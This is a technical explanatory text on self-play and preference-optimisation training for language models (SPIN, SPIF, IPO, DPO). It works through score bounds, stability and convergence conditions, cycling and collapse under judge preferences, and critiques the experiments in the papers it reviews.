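The numerator never exceeds the denominator in absolute value, so f lies between −1/c and 1/c. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) derived this score for control tasks, and Li and colleagues adapted it to language models. *IQ-Learn* had already found that penalising scores only on the expert's data made training unstable in continuous control. This may be because the score under that penalty, (1 − π/p)/(2c) in the table above, has no lower limit where the data are rare.

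SPIN's exact score, log(p/π) plus a constant, has no limit in either direction. The two scores are related by

f = (1/c) tanh( ½ log(p/π) ),

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and is almost a straight line near zero.

| p/π | SPIN's score, log(p/π) | SPIF's score times c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999998 |

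The bound matters most for data responses that the model never samples. In the earlier example, a sampling cutoff removes A from the losers, and a SPIN round pushes the policy towards (1, 0, 0) at every β. An exact SPIF round with cβ = 0.5 ends at (0.78, 0.13, 0.09), which still overshoots but leaves all three responses with positive probability.

### One round and its stability

The policy step is the same as in SPIN, π_(t+1) ∝ π_t e^(f/β), and Li and colleagues again merge the two steps by fitting the score s = β log(π/π_t) directly:

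L = ½ E_p[ (s − 1/c)² ] + ½ E_(π_t)[ (s + 1/c)² ].

This is a regression with the label 1/c for data and −1/c for samples. Like SPACE, it classifies each output separately.

In the running example with cβ = 0.5, the two-step round multiplies the odds of A to B by e^0.857 and those of C to B by e^(−0.857), and ends at (0.48, 0.31, 0.22). The merged loss ends at (0.48, 0.30, 0.21). The results differ slightly because the merged loss leaves out the normalising constant, as SPACE's loss does at a scale other than 1.

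If π_t = p, the best score is zero everywhere and the policy stays at p. A tabular policy has no other fixed point, because f is constant across responses only if p/π_t is constant. For a limited model, the first gradient of a round is β/c times the supervised fine-tuning gradient, so the fixed points satisfy the same condition as in maximum likelihood.

The policy step in LS-IQ rewards entropy instead of penalising distance from π_t. At π = p the score is zero, so the entropy bonus would push the policy towards the uniform distribution, much as in T-SPIN. Al-Hafez and colleagues also point out that the penalty E_π[f²] depends on the policy, so an exact policy step should maximise the average of f + (c/2)f². Li and colleagues omit the (c/2)f² term. This changes the way large errors shrink, but it doesn't affect the fixed point or the behaviour close to it, where f² is negligible.

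Let e be the log-ratio log(p/π_t) of a response. The round changes it to

e − (1/(cβ)) tanh(e/2) + constant.

For small e, tanh(e/2) is about e/2, so each round multiplies the error in the log-odds by

1 − 1/(2cβ).

The match is stable when this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires cβ > 1/4. Under the same condition, the two-step rounds converge from any starting model that covers the same responses as p. The slope of tanh(e/2) never exceeds 1/2, so a round cannot overshoot an error by more than the error's own size.

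The table follows the probability of A, which is 0.50 in the data.

| cβ | Factor near p | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Close to p, SPIF behaves like SPIN with β replaced by 2cβ. Farther away, its bounded scores limit the error that an unstable setting can cause. With a factor of −1.5, for example, SPIN drives the probability of A to 0.0002 by the fourth round, whereas SPIF keeps oscillating between too many As and too few. SPIF's log-odds error never exceeds its starting size or 2/(cβ), whichever is larger.

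The same bound slows the correction of large errors. At cβ = 0.5, a round can change the log-odds between two responses by at most 4. If the log-odds between a long response from the data and a long sample are off by 40, SPIF needs at least ten rounds to correct them, while one exact SPIN round at β = 1 removes the whole error.

### A squared loss on pairs

Scoring each output separately isn't necessary for a bounded score. IPO, a variant of DPO, keeps the pairs but penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target γ. With provenance labels and losers from π_t, the loss is

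E[ ( s(y) − s(y′) − γ )² ], with y drawn from p and y′ from π_t.

Setting its slope in s(y) to zero gives

p(y) ( s(y) − E_(π_t)[s] − γ ) + π_t(y) ( s(y) − E_p[s] + γ ) = 0.

Solving for s(y), and then for the two averages, yields

s(y) = ( γ/(1 + X) ) (p(y) − π_t(y)) / (p(y) + π_t(y)) + constant,

where X is χ²(p‖M), computed with π_t, and lies between 0 and 1. Apart from the constant, which cancels in every margin, this is SPIF's score with 1/c replaced by a number between γ/2 and γ. The lowest possible loss is γ²(1 − X)/(1 + X), so the pairwise loss also measures the mixed chi-squared divergence.

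In the example, X is 0.129. A round with γ/β = 2 ends at (0.44, 0.31, 0.24), slightly short of where SPIF ends. Near p, X goes to zero and the factor becomes 1 − γ/(2β), so the match is stable when β > γ/4. IPO normally sets the target for the plain difference of log-ratios to 1/(2β), which makes the condition β > 1/8, compared with β > 1/2 for SPIN.

### The duality-gap theorem

Li and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the general game, in which each player improves gradually over K rounds. Write J(π, f) for E_p[f] − E_π[f], and let π̄ and f̄ be the averages of all K policies and all K scores. The duality gap is

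max over f of J(π̄, f) − min over π of J(π, f̄).

It adds up what the two players could still gain by responding optimally to each other's average. Theorem 4.4 bounds it by a constant times

(D + B) R² / √K.

Here R caps the size of every score, D is the largest KL(p‖π) over policies π in the class, and B measures the spread of the score class. The theorem assumes the identity link, a realizable p and a realizable best score. It sets β to √K/D, so a longer run needs a larger β from the start.

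If the class contains every score within the cap, the gap is at least 2R times the total variation distance between p and the average policy π̄, so a small gap means the two are close.

Li and colleagues argue that SPIF has a tighter guarantee than SPIN because its scores are bounded, with R = 1/c. The theorem gives a bound only if the cap is finite. A smaller cap is less clearly useful, because reducing R also shrinks the payoffs used to measure the gap. In the proof, the policy player's share of K times the gap is at most KR²/(2β) + βD. If β is proportional to R, both terms are proportional to R, and R cancels when the gap is converted to total variation. The same rescaling works for the score player.

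### The average policy and the last policy

The theorem applies to the average policy π̄, but developers deploy the last policy. To use π̄, they would have to keep all K models and pick one at random for each response.

For SPIN at β = 0.5, the average policy is much closer to p than the policy from any single round. The exact rounds alternate between (0.20, 0.30, 0.50) and (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), whose total variation distances from p are 0.30 and 0.27. Their average, (0.48, 0.24, 0.27), is at a distance of only 0.07.

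Such cycles are common in games. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who gradually shift towards strategies that have done well so far. In continuous time, and in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, though the average strategies still converge. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap of the average strategies equals the players' total regret divided by the number of rounds, where regret is the payoff lost relative to the best fixed strategy. Low regret therefore guarantees that the average strategies have a small duality gap, but the strategies themselves can still cycle.

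The imitation game can cycle for the same reason. Suppose both players adjust gradually near p. A response's score rises while the model under-produces it, and its probability rises while its score is positive. When the probability reaches the right level, the score is still positive, so the probability keeps rising. The equations are those of a spring without friction, so the probability oscillates around the right level without settling.

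SPIF's penalty acts as friction by constantly pulling the scores towards zero. Theorem 4.4 replaces the penalty with a hard cap, which does not pull scores within the cap towards zero. For exact SPIF rounds, which refit the score from scratch, the condition cβ > 1/4 gives the stronger result that the last policy converges to p. This result assumes a tabular policy and unlimited data, and Li and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

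Cai and colleagues also give a procedure that converts one learning method into another whose last strategies are the first method's average strategies. It applies to games whose payoffs are linear in each player's choice, such as the imitation game without a penalty. Applying it to a language model would require training one network to reproduce an average of several policies.

### The settings in the experiments

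Li and colleagues used β = 0.001 and c = 2, so cβ was 0.002, far below 1/4. An exact round of the loss above would multiply log-odds errors by −249. But the training loss has an additional term,

(ζ/2) E[ ( log(π/π_t) )² ],

averaged over data and samples, with ζ = 0.001. With this term the factor becomes

1 − β/( c(2β² + ζ) ),

which is about 0.5, so the match is stable. The term also limits the change in a response's log-probability to about 1 nat per exact round, before normalisation. That is very little for a response of up to 256 tokens.

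This result depends on the formula as printed for the practical algorithm. Li and colleagues derive that formula from a proposition in which the squared quantity is β log(π/π_t). Using that quantity makes the term a million times smaller and leaves the factor near −249. They describe the term as keeping the new score close to the previous round's, but in both versions it pulls the score towards zero.

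Two ablations on Qwen3-4B are relevant to these calculations. In one, which varied c, the average benchmark score was highest at c = 2 and lower at 0.5 and 8. With the additional term as printed, the factors for c = 0.5, 2 and 8 are −1.00, 0.50 and 0.88, so errors would barely shrink at 0.5, halve each round at 2 and shrink slowly at 8. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.5 to the larger scores and the one at 8 to a margin too narrow to separate data from samples.

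The other ablation removed the additional term, and the average score on four benchmarks after three rounds fell from 66.67 to 66.04. Without the term, training each round to its exact minimum would have changed log-probabilities by hundreds of nats and destroyed the model. The small drop indicates that these rounds, like SPIN's, ended long before reaching that minimum.

### Results

The experiments used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B, with 50,000 examples from UltraChat. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning, SPIN with its official code and recommended settings, and SPACE. The self-play methods ran for three rounds of three epochs each, and later rounds combined the two most recent sets of samples. The table gives the mean of ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, followed by GSM8K accuracy.

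| | Start | Fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 63.24 | 64.88 | 64.78 | 65.70 | 66.67 |
| Mistral-7B, four benchmarks | 63.16 | 64.30 | 64.47 | 64.81 | 65.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 72.91 | 73.29 | 73.35 | 73.62 | 74.02 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 84.91 | 85.67 | 86.31 | 87.24 | 88.55 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.36 | 36.94 | 39.13 | 39.52 | 40.44 |

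SPIF came first in every row, but its lead over SPACE on the four benchmarks was at most one point and shrank to 0.4 on the largest model. The figures cover five random seeds, but Li and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gaps is noise.

They also plot scores and gradients during training. SPIF's scores were much smaller than SPIN's, and they take this as support for the theory of bounded scores. But the plotted score is β times a log-ratio, and β was 0.001 for SPIF, compared with 0.1 in most of the original SPIN rounds. The same change in the policy would therefore produce a score a hundred times smaller in SPIF than in those rounds.

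The initial gradient norms, near 10^4 for SPIN and at most about 10^2 for SPIF, have a similar explanation. The first gradient is the fine-tuning gradient multiplied by β/2 in SPIN and by β/c in SPIF, and these multipliers again differ by a factor of 100. Later in training, SPIN's gradient collapsed while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100, which reflects a real difference between the losses. SPIF's squared loss keeps correcting the outputs until they reach their labels, and pushes them back if they go past.

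None of these experiments measured how close the policy came to p. In a longer run on Qwen3-4B, benchmark scores levelled off after the third of six rounds. Li and colleagues interpret this as the ceiling expected of an imitation method, but the plateau is ambiguous in the same way as SPIN's. One published sample suggests that the policy did not yet closely match p after the first round. When asked where to try traditional sweets in Jaipur, the model named a single shop with a history of over 100 years. The dataset's response has the same form but names a different shop, with a history of over 300 years.

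SPIF's own loss could provide a measurement. For any score function, the loss without the additional term is at least

(1 − χ²(p‖M))/c².

At c = 2, this is 0.25 if the model matches the data and 0.218 for the starting model in the running example. The classifier test suggested for SPIN could therefore also use this loss, and the amount by which the loss falls below 0.25 on unseen prompts would give a lower bound on the divergence.

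## Iterated IPO and DPO: a judge decides which output wins

SPIN, SPACE and SPIF can settle at p because provenance labels no longer favour any response once the model matches the data. But a judge's preferences remain even then, so they can push a policy away from p even if training starts there. This is easiest to see in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose optimum has an explicit formula for any judge.

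### IPO and its closed form

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO because DPO ignores its own penalty for leaving π_ref when the labels are unanimous. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a comparison distribution μ, minus a KL penalty:

E[ w(y, y′) ] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

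The parameter η equals 1/β, so a larger η lets the policy move further. (In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues call it β, although it acts in the opposite direction to DPO's β.) Let W(y) be the win rate of a response, meaning its average probability of beating a draw from μ. The objective is then the RLHF objective with W as the reward, and its optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( ηW(y) ).

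The formula holds for any judge, including one whose preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so one round changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^η.

Azar and colleagues show that IPO's squared loss on pairs, described in the previous section, reaches this optimum without a reward model if both responses in a pair come independently from μ. The target for the difference in log-ratios is η/2. Write u(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Setting the slope of the loss in u(y) to zero gives

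u(y) − (average of u over μ) = η( W(y) − 1/2 ),

which is the closed form up to normalisation. The solution is unique if μ and π_ref cover the same responses. If μ leaves some out, the loss doesn't determine their probabilities, as in DPO.

Suppose there are two equally likely responses and the judge always prefers the first. The first response's win rate is 3/4 and the second's is 1/4, because half of each response's opponents are copies of itself. IPO gives the first response a final probability of σ(η/2), which is 0.62 at η = 1 and 0.993 at η = 10. DPO pushes that probability towards 1 at every β. When Azar and colleagues trained small tabular policies on three responses with one label per pair, DPO became deterministic at every setting, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

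### Comparing samples with fixed reference outputs

Suppose a judge compares the model's outputs with responses from the dataset, so μ = p. In the running example, the judge again has Bradley–Terry weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. A beats a random response from the data 61% of the time, B 45% and C 30%.

If π_ref stays fixed, one exact round gives π_ref tilted towards the responses that do well against the data. Another round with the same π_ref gives the same policy, so training has already reached its fixed point. If the reference policy becomes the newly trained model after each round, the tilts multiply:

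π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( tηW(y) ).

Thus t rounds at η have the same result as one round at tη, and the table covers both cases.

| Single round at η, or number of rounds at η = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

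After the sixth round, the policy is close to p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but only because this judge happens to favour the responses that the starting model under-produces. The updates don't shrink near p, and a policy that starts exactly at p moves to (0.55, 0.28, 0.16) in one round at η = 1. With a renewed reference policy, the probability eventually concentrates on the response with the highest win rate.

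That response need not be the one that beats every other. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. Against draws from p, B has the highest win rate, 56.5% compared with 52.5% for A, because it beats C so often. Repeated rounds therefore concentrate the policy on B, although the judge prefers A to B. Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ there is a judge for which such a reversal happens. If one response beats all the others, it does have the highest win rate when it is also the opponent in most comparisons.

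Developers might pair one sample from the model with one output from the data, which breaks the assumption that both come from the same μ. The IPO loss then gives slightly different scores. For the Bradley–Terry judge at η = 5, the policy ends at (0.449, 0.311, 0.240), compared with (0.454, 0.306, 0.241) from the formula. DPO's exact optimum for this judge is the same for any pairs that cover all the responses, so the reference outputs serve only as comparisons for the model's samples.

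Judged and provenance labels can agree early in training. If every data output is better than anything the model produces, the data output wins under both. The labels diverge as the model starts to produce some of the responses in the data.

### A judge who cannot tell the outputs apart

If the judge picks at random, an exact IPO round returns π_ref, as a DPO round does, so the model doesn't move towards p whether the reference policy is fixed or updated. With a fixed reference, the model stays where it started, or returns there after a disturbance. If the reference is reset to the current policy each round, every policy is a fixed point and nothing corrects a disturbance.

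Using a finite number of labels can make the second case worse. With five random labels per pair, no pair can be tied, so the estimated win rates almost always differ. Suppose A happens to win three of its five comparisons with each of B and C, and B wins three of five against C. If every round reuses these labels at η = 1, the log-odds of A to B rise by 0.08 per round, and after 50 rounds the odds have grown by a factor of about 55. With fresh labels each round, the log-odds drift at random.

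An overall tie is also weak evidence of a match. In the example with the Bradley–Terry judge, a policy that never produces C, and produces A 31% of the time and B 69%, wins half of its comparisons with the data. Developers often report win rates against reference outputs, but a rate of 50% only means that the judge favors neither source on average.

### Two mixing parameters

Chen and colleagues study rounds that lie between the fixed and renewed versions. One parameter, α, controls how closely the reference policy follows the current model. The other, λ, is the share of responses that come from the current model instead of from a fixed distribution. With p as the fixed distribution, round t uses

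reference policy ∝ π_t^α π_ref^(1−α) and μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)p.

Inserting these into the closed form gives

log π_(t+1) = α log π_t + (1 − α) log π_ref + ηW_t + constant,

where W_t contains the win rates against μ_t. When α is below 1, setting π_(t+1) = π_t shows that a fixed point must satisfy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( ηW(y)/(1 − α) ).

So a reference policy that mostly follows the model has the same effect on the fixed point as a larger η. At α = 0.9, the effective value is ten times η.

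| α | λ | Set-up | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fixed reference policy, opponents from the data | π_ref tilted by win rates against the data |
| 1 | 0 | renewed reference policy, opponents from the data | the response with the highest win rate against the data |
| 0 | 1 | fixed reference policy, opponents from the model | π_ref tilted by win rates against the model itself, if the rounds converge |
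| 1 | 1 | renewed reference policy, opponents from the model | the best response if the judge is consistent, cycling if preferences are circular |

The earlier judge, who prefers A to B but gives B the higher win rate against the data, shows why λ can matter. With α = λ = 1, C becomes rare, so B can no longer gain from beating it, and A eventually becomes the dominant output.

### Convergence and cycling

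The rounds can converge only if the change in win rates from one round to the next is small enough. Chen and colleagues prove that there is a single fixed point, reached from any starting policy, if

α + (ηλ/2) N < 1.

Here N is the spectral norm of the matrix with entries w(y, y′) − 1/2, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For the Bradley–Terry judge, N is 0.38, so with α = 0 and λ = 1 the theorem guarantees convergence for η below 5.2.

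Without further knowledge of the judge, Chen and colleagues bound N by (K − 1)/2 for K possible responses, which is useless for a language model. A different measure of distance removes the dependence on K. Let D be the largest difference between two policies in the log-odds of any two responses. Their probabilities then differ by at most D/2, summed in absolute value over all responses. This can change the difference between two win rates by at most λD/2. Each round therefore multiplies D by at most α + ηλ/2, and the rounds converge whenever

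α + ηλ/2 < 1,

however many responses there are. At η = 10 with a fixed reference policy, the condition holds if less than a fifth of the sampled responses come from the current model.

Beyond such limits, circular preferences can keep the policy moving forever. Chen and colleagues analyse a judge who treats three responses like rock, paper and scissors, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 1/2 + a. The reference policy and the fixed sampling distribution are both uniform, and so is the fixed point. It is unstable if

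α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

Near the fixed point, each round rotates the policy around it and multiplies the distance by the square root of the left-hand side. For a judge with 75% preferences (a = 0.25) and λ = 1, the two results give these limits:

| α | Convergence guaranteed for η below | Fixed point unstable for η above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 3.02 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |

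Between the two limits, the policy returns to the fixed point after a small disturbance, but the theorem doesn't rule out cycles farther away. At α = 1 and η = 1, the policy takes about 44 rounds to circle the fixed point, and its distance from that point grows by 1% per round, so a run of a few rounds would show only a slow drift. Taking half the samples from the fixed distribution (λ = 0.5) doubles every nonzero limit.

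### Collapse under consistent preferences

With a strongly transitive judge, the danger is that the policy may concentrate on the top response. Chen and colleagues also assume that each response does strictly better than the one ranked just below it against at least one opponent. Under these assumptions, if α = 1 and λ < 1, the probability of the top response tends to one, and the entropy falls in every round after some point.

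If α is below 1, the policy never becomes fully deterministic, because the log-odds between neighbouring responses stay within a finite distance of their values under π_ref. But it can come close. In the running example with η = 1 and opponents from the data, the fixed point gives A a probability of 0.71 at α = 0.9 and 0.94 at α = 0.95. Using the model's own samples as opponents changes the probability at α = 0.9 by less than 0.01.

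Chen and colleagues give a lower bound on the top response's eventual probability,

1 − 1/( exp( ηλδ/(2(1 − α)) ) − 1 ),

where δ is the smallest win-rate advantage of one response over the next that the fixed sampling distribution guarantees. The formula needs two corrections. Its factor λ comes from a slip in the proof and makes the bound empty at λ = 0, where the table above shows collapse without any on-policy sampling. The formula also leaves out the starting odds under π_ref. Suppose there are two responses, the judge always prefers the first, η = 20, λ = 0.5 and α = 0. The formula guarantees the first response a probability of about 0.60. If π_ref produces it only once in 100,000 samples, however, the exact round raises it only to 0.18.

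They also conclude that a more diverse reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent concentration. This is true at α = 1, where the starting model's influence fades, but for smaller α, π_ref remains a factor in the fixed point.

### Which results carry over to DPO

DPO's solution has no closed form for a general judge, but by its first-order condition, the average win rate predicted from the scores must equal W(y) for each response y. This predicted average increases with the response's score, so DPO's scores rank responses by win rate, as IPO's do. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a gap in win rates requires a DPO score gap at least four times as large. At the same η, an exact DPO round therefore concentrates the policy more than an IPO round.

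This ranking argument casts doubt on one of Azar and colleagues' examples, which has four responses. Response A beats each of the others 75% of the time, while response B beats one opponent 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Azar and colleagues report that IPO prefers A and DPO prefers B. With uniformly sampled pairs, A's average win rate is 69% and B's is 50%, so DPO's exact optimum would also favor A. The reported difference may come from how the labels were sampled or from incomplete training.

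The collapse results carry over, and the DPO version of the theorem does include the starting odds under π_ref. So does the instability under rock-paper-scissors preferences, with a lower threshold:

α² + 16a²η²λ²/3 ≥ 1.

With 75% preferences, a fixed reference policy and λ = 1, the uniform policy stops attracting nearby policies once η reaches 1.73, or once β falls to 0.58. Exact rounds at β = 0.1 would be far inside the unstable range.

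With a Bradley–Terry judge, DPO's exact scores do not depend on the sampling distribution, so λ has no effect. For α below 1, the rounds always converge, to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/(β(1 − α)) ).

At α = 1 and β = 1, the probability of A in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.42, 0.65 and 0.82 over three rounds, and then tends to one. With α = 0, λ = 0.5 and p as the fixed distribution, the rounds converge at every η, but the general convergence theorem for DPO covers this judge only for η below about 0.003.

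### Simulations on HelpSteer preferences

Chen and colleagues ran the dynamics on the preference matrices they built from HelpSteer ratings, with four responses per prompt. They kept 4,924 strongly transitive matrices and 118 cyclic ones, and discarded the other 2,455. Each run started from a uniform policy and lasted 3,000 iterations.

On the cyclic matrices, the policy mostly settled when α and ηλ were small, and its oscillations grew larger on average as either increased. In one example, it kept oscillating at α = 0.9 with ηλ = 0.4 and at α = 0.45 with ηλ = 8. On the strongly transitive matrices, the final entropy fell to nearly zero as α or ηλ increased. When Chen and colleagues varied η and λ separately, however, a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy. This contradicts their reading of the collapse bound, in which on-policy sampling drives concentration, and is consistent with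 the corrected version, in which η and α drive it.

The DPO simulations showed the same kinds of behaviour, but α had little effect on the size of the oscillations. For selected matrices, Chen and colleagues also estimated each preference from only five simulated comparisons. Convergence, collapse and cycling still occurred, but their timing varied greatly between sets of labels.

These simulations are better evidence for the formulas than for how often deployed models cycle or collapse, because they didn't involve a language model. Each iteration applied the exact update to four probabilities, whereas real training shares parameters between responses and usually stops before the minimum. The SPIN, SPACE and SPIF runs described earlier lasted at most six rounds, compared with 3,000 in the simulations. Even with a random attribute for each pair, only 1.6% of all matrices produced cycles.

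### Nash equilibrium as the target

When preferences are circular, no single response is best, so some methods look for a Nash equilibrium instead. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers that player's response, so the payoffs add up to one. A policy is a symmetric equilibrium if no other policy beats it more than half the time. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists when there are finitely many responses.

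Suppose a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 55%. The equilibrium is to produce A, B and C with probabilities (0.25, 0.125, 0.625), against which each response wins half the time. This equilibrium does not depend on p or the starting model. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to be the equilibrium, the preferences would have to be circular with margins in particular proportions, for example 60%, 75% and 65% for the same three comparisons. If one response beats all the others, the only equilibrium is to produce it every time, so p can be the equilibrium only if the data contain no other response.

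Li and colleagues separate methods that use a preference judge from those that imitate a dataset, such as SPIN. The judge-based methods include SPPO (self-play preference optimization), which treats training as a constant-sum game and uses a squared loss, and INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), which adds a KL penalty relative to a reference policy. They fit both groups into one imitation framework, where the distance is between the data and the model for dataset-imitating methods and between winning and losing samples for judge-based ones.

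If both responses in a pair come from π, the winners follow the distribution 2π(y)W(y), where W(y) is the win rate of y against π. For the starting model and the Bradley–Terry judge, this is (0.28, 0.33, 0.39). A model that imitates its own winners has a new target after every round unless all the responses it produces have a win rate of 1/2. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no other response has a higher win rate.

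A KL penalty in both players' payoffs changes the equilibrium to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( ηW_π(y) ),

where W_π is the win rate against π itself. This is the fixed point of the dynamics above with α = 0 and λ = 1. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm from earlier work on learning Nash equilibria from human feedback. The regularised equilibrium exists at every η, but exact rounds may circle around it, as the rock-paper-scissors judge shows. Smaller steps or more samples from a fixed distribution can restore convergence without making p the target.

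### A recipe named SPIN with a different equilibrium

A method's name doesn't always show which kind of label it uses. verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, includes a recipe called SPIN. As verl's *Recipe* (2025) explains, the current model generates several responses to each prompt, a rule ranks them, and a DPO loss trains the model on the resulting pairs. Developers can also copy the current model into the reference policy at regular intervals. The example trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. The documentation acknowledges that the original SPIN uses a fixed dataset as its target, and presents the change as a way to exceed the quality of human-written data.

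Suppose the rule ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and forms no pairs from two correct answers. If A and B are correct and C is not, training pushes the probability of C towards zero. Any policy that produces only A and B is then a fixed point, because no informative pairs remain, and the rule doesn't determine how often A and B should each occur. The original SPIN would instead train the policy towards the proportions in the dataset, including the 20% of responses that are C.
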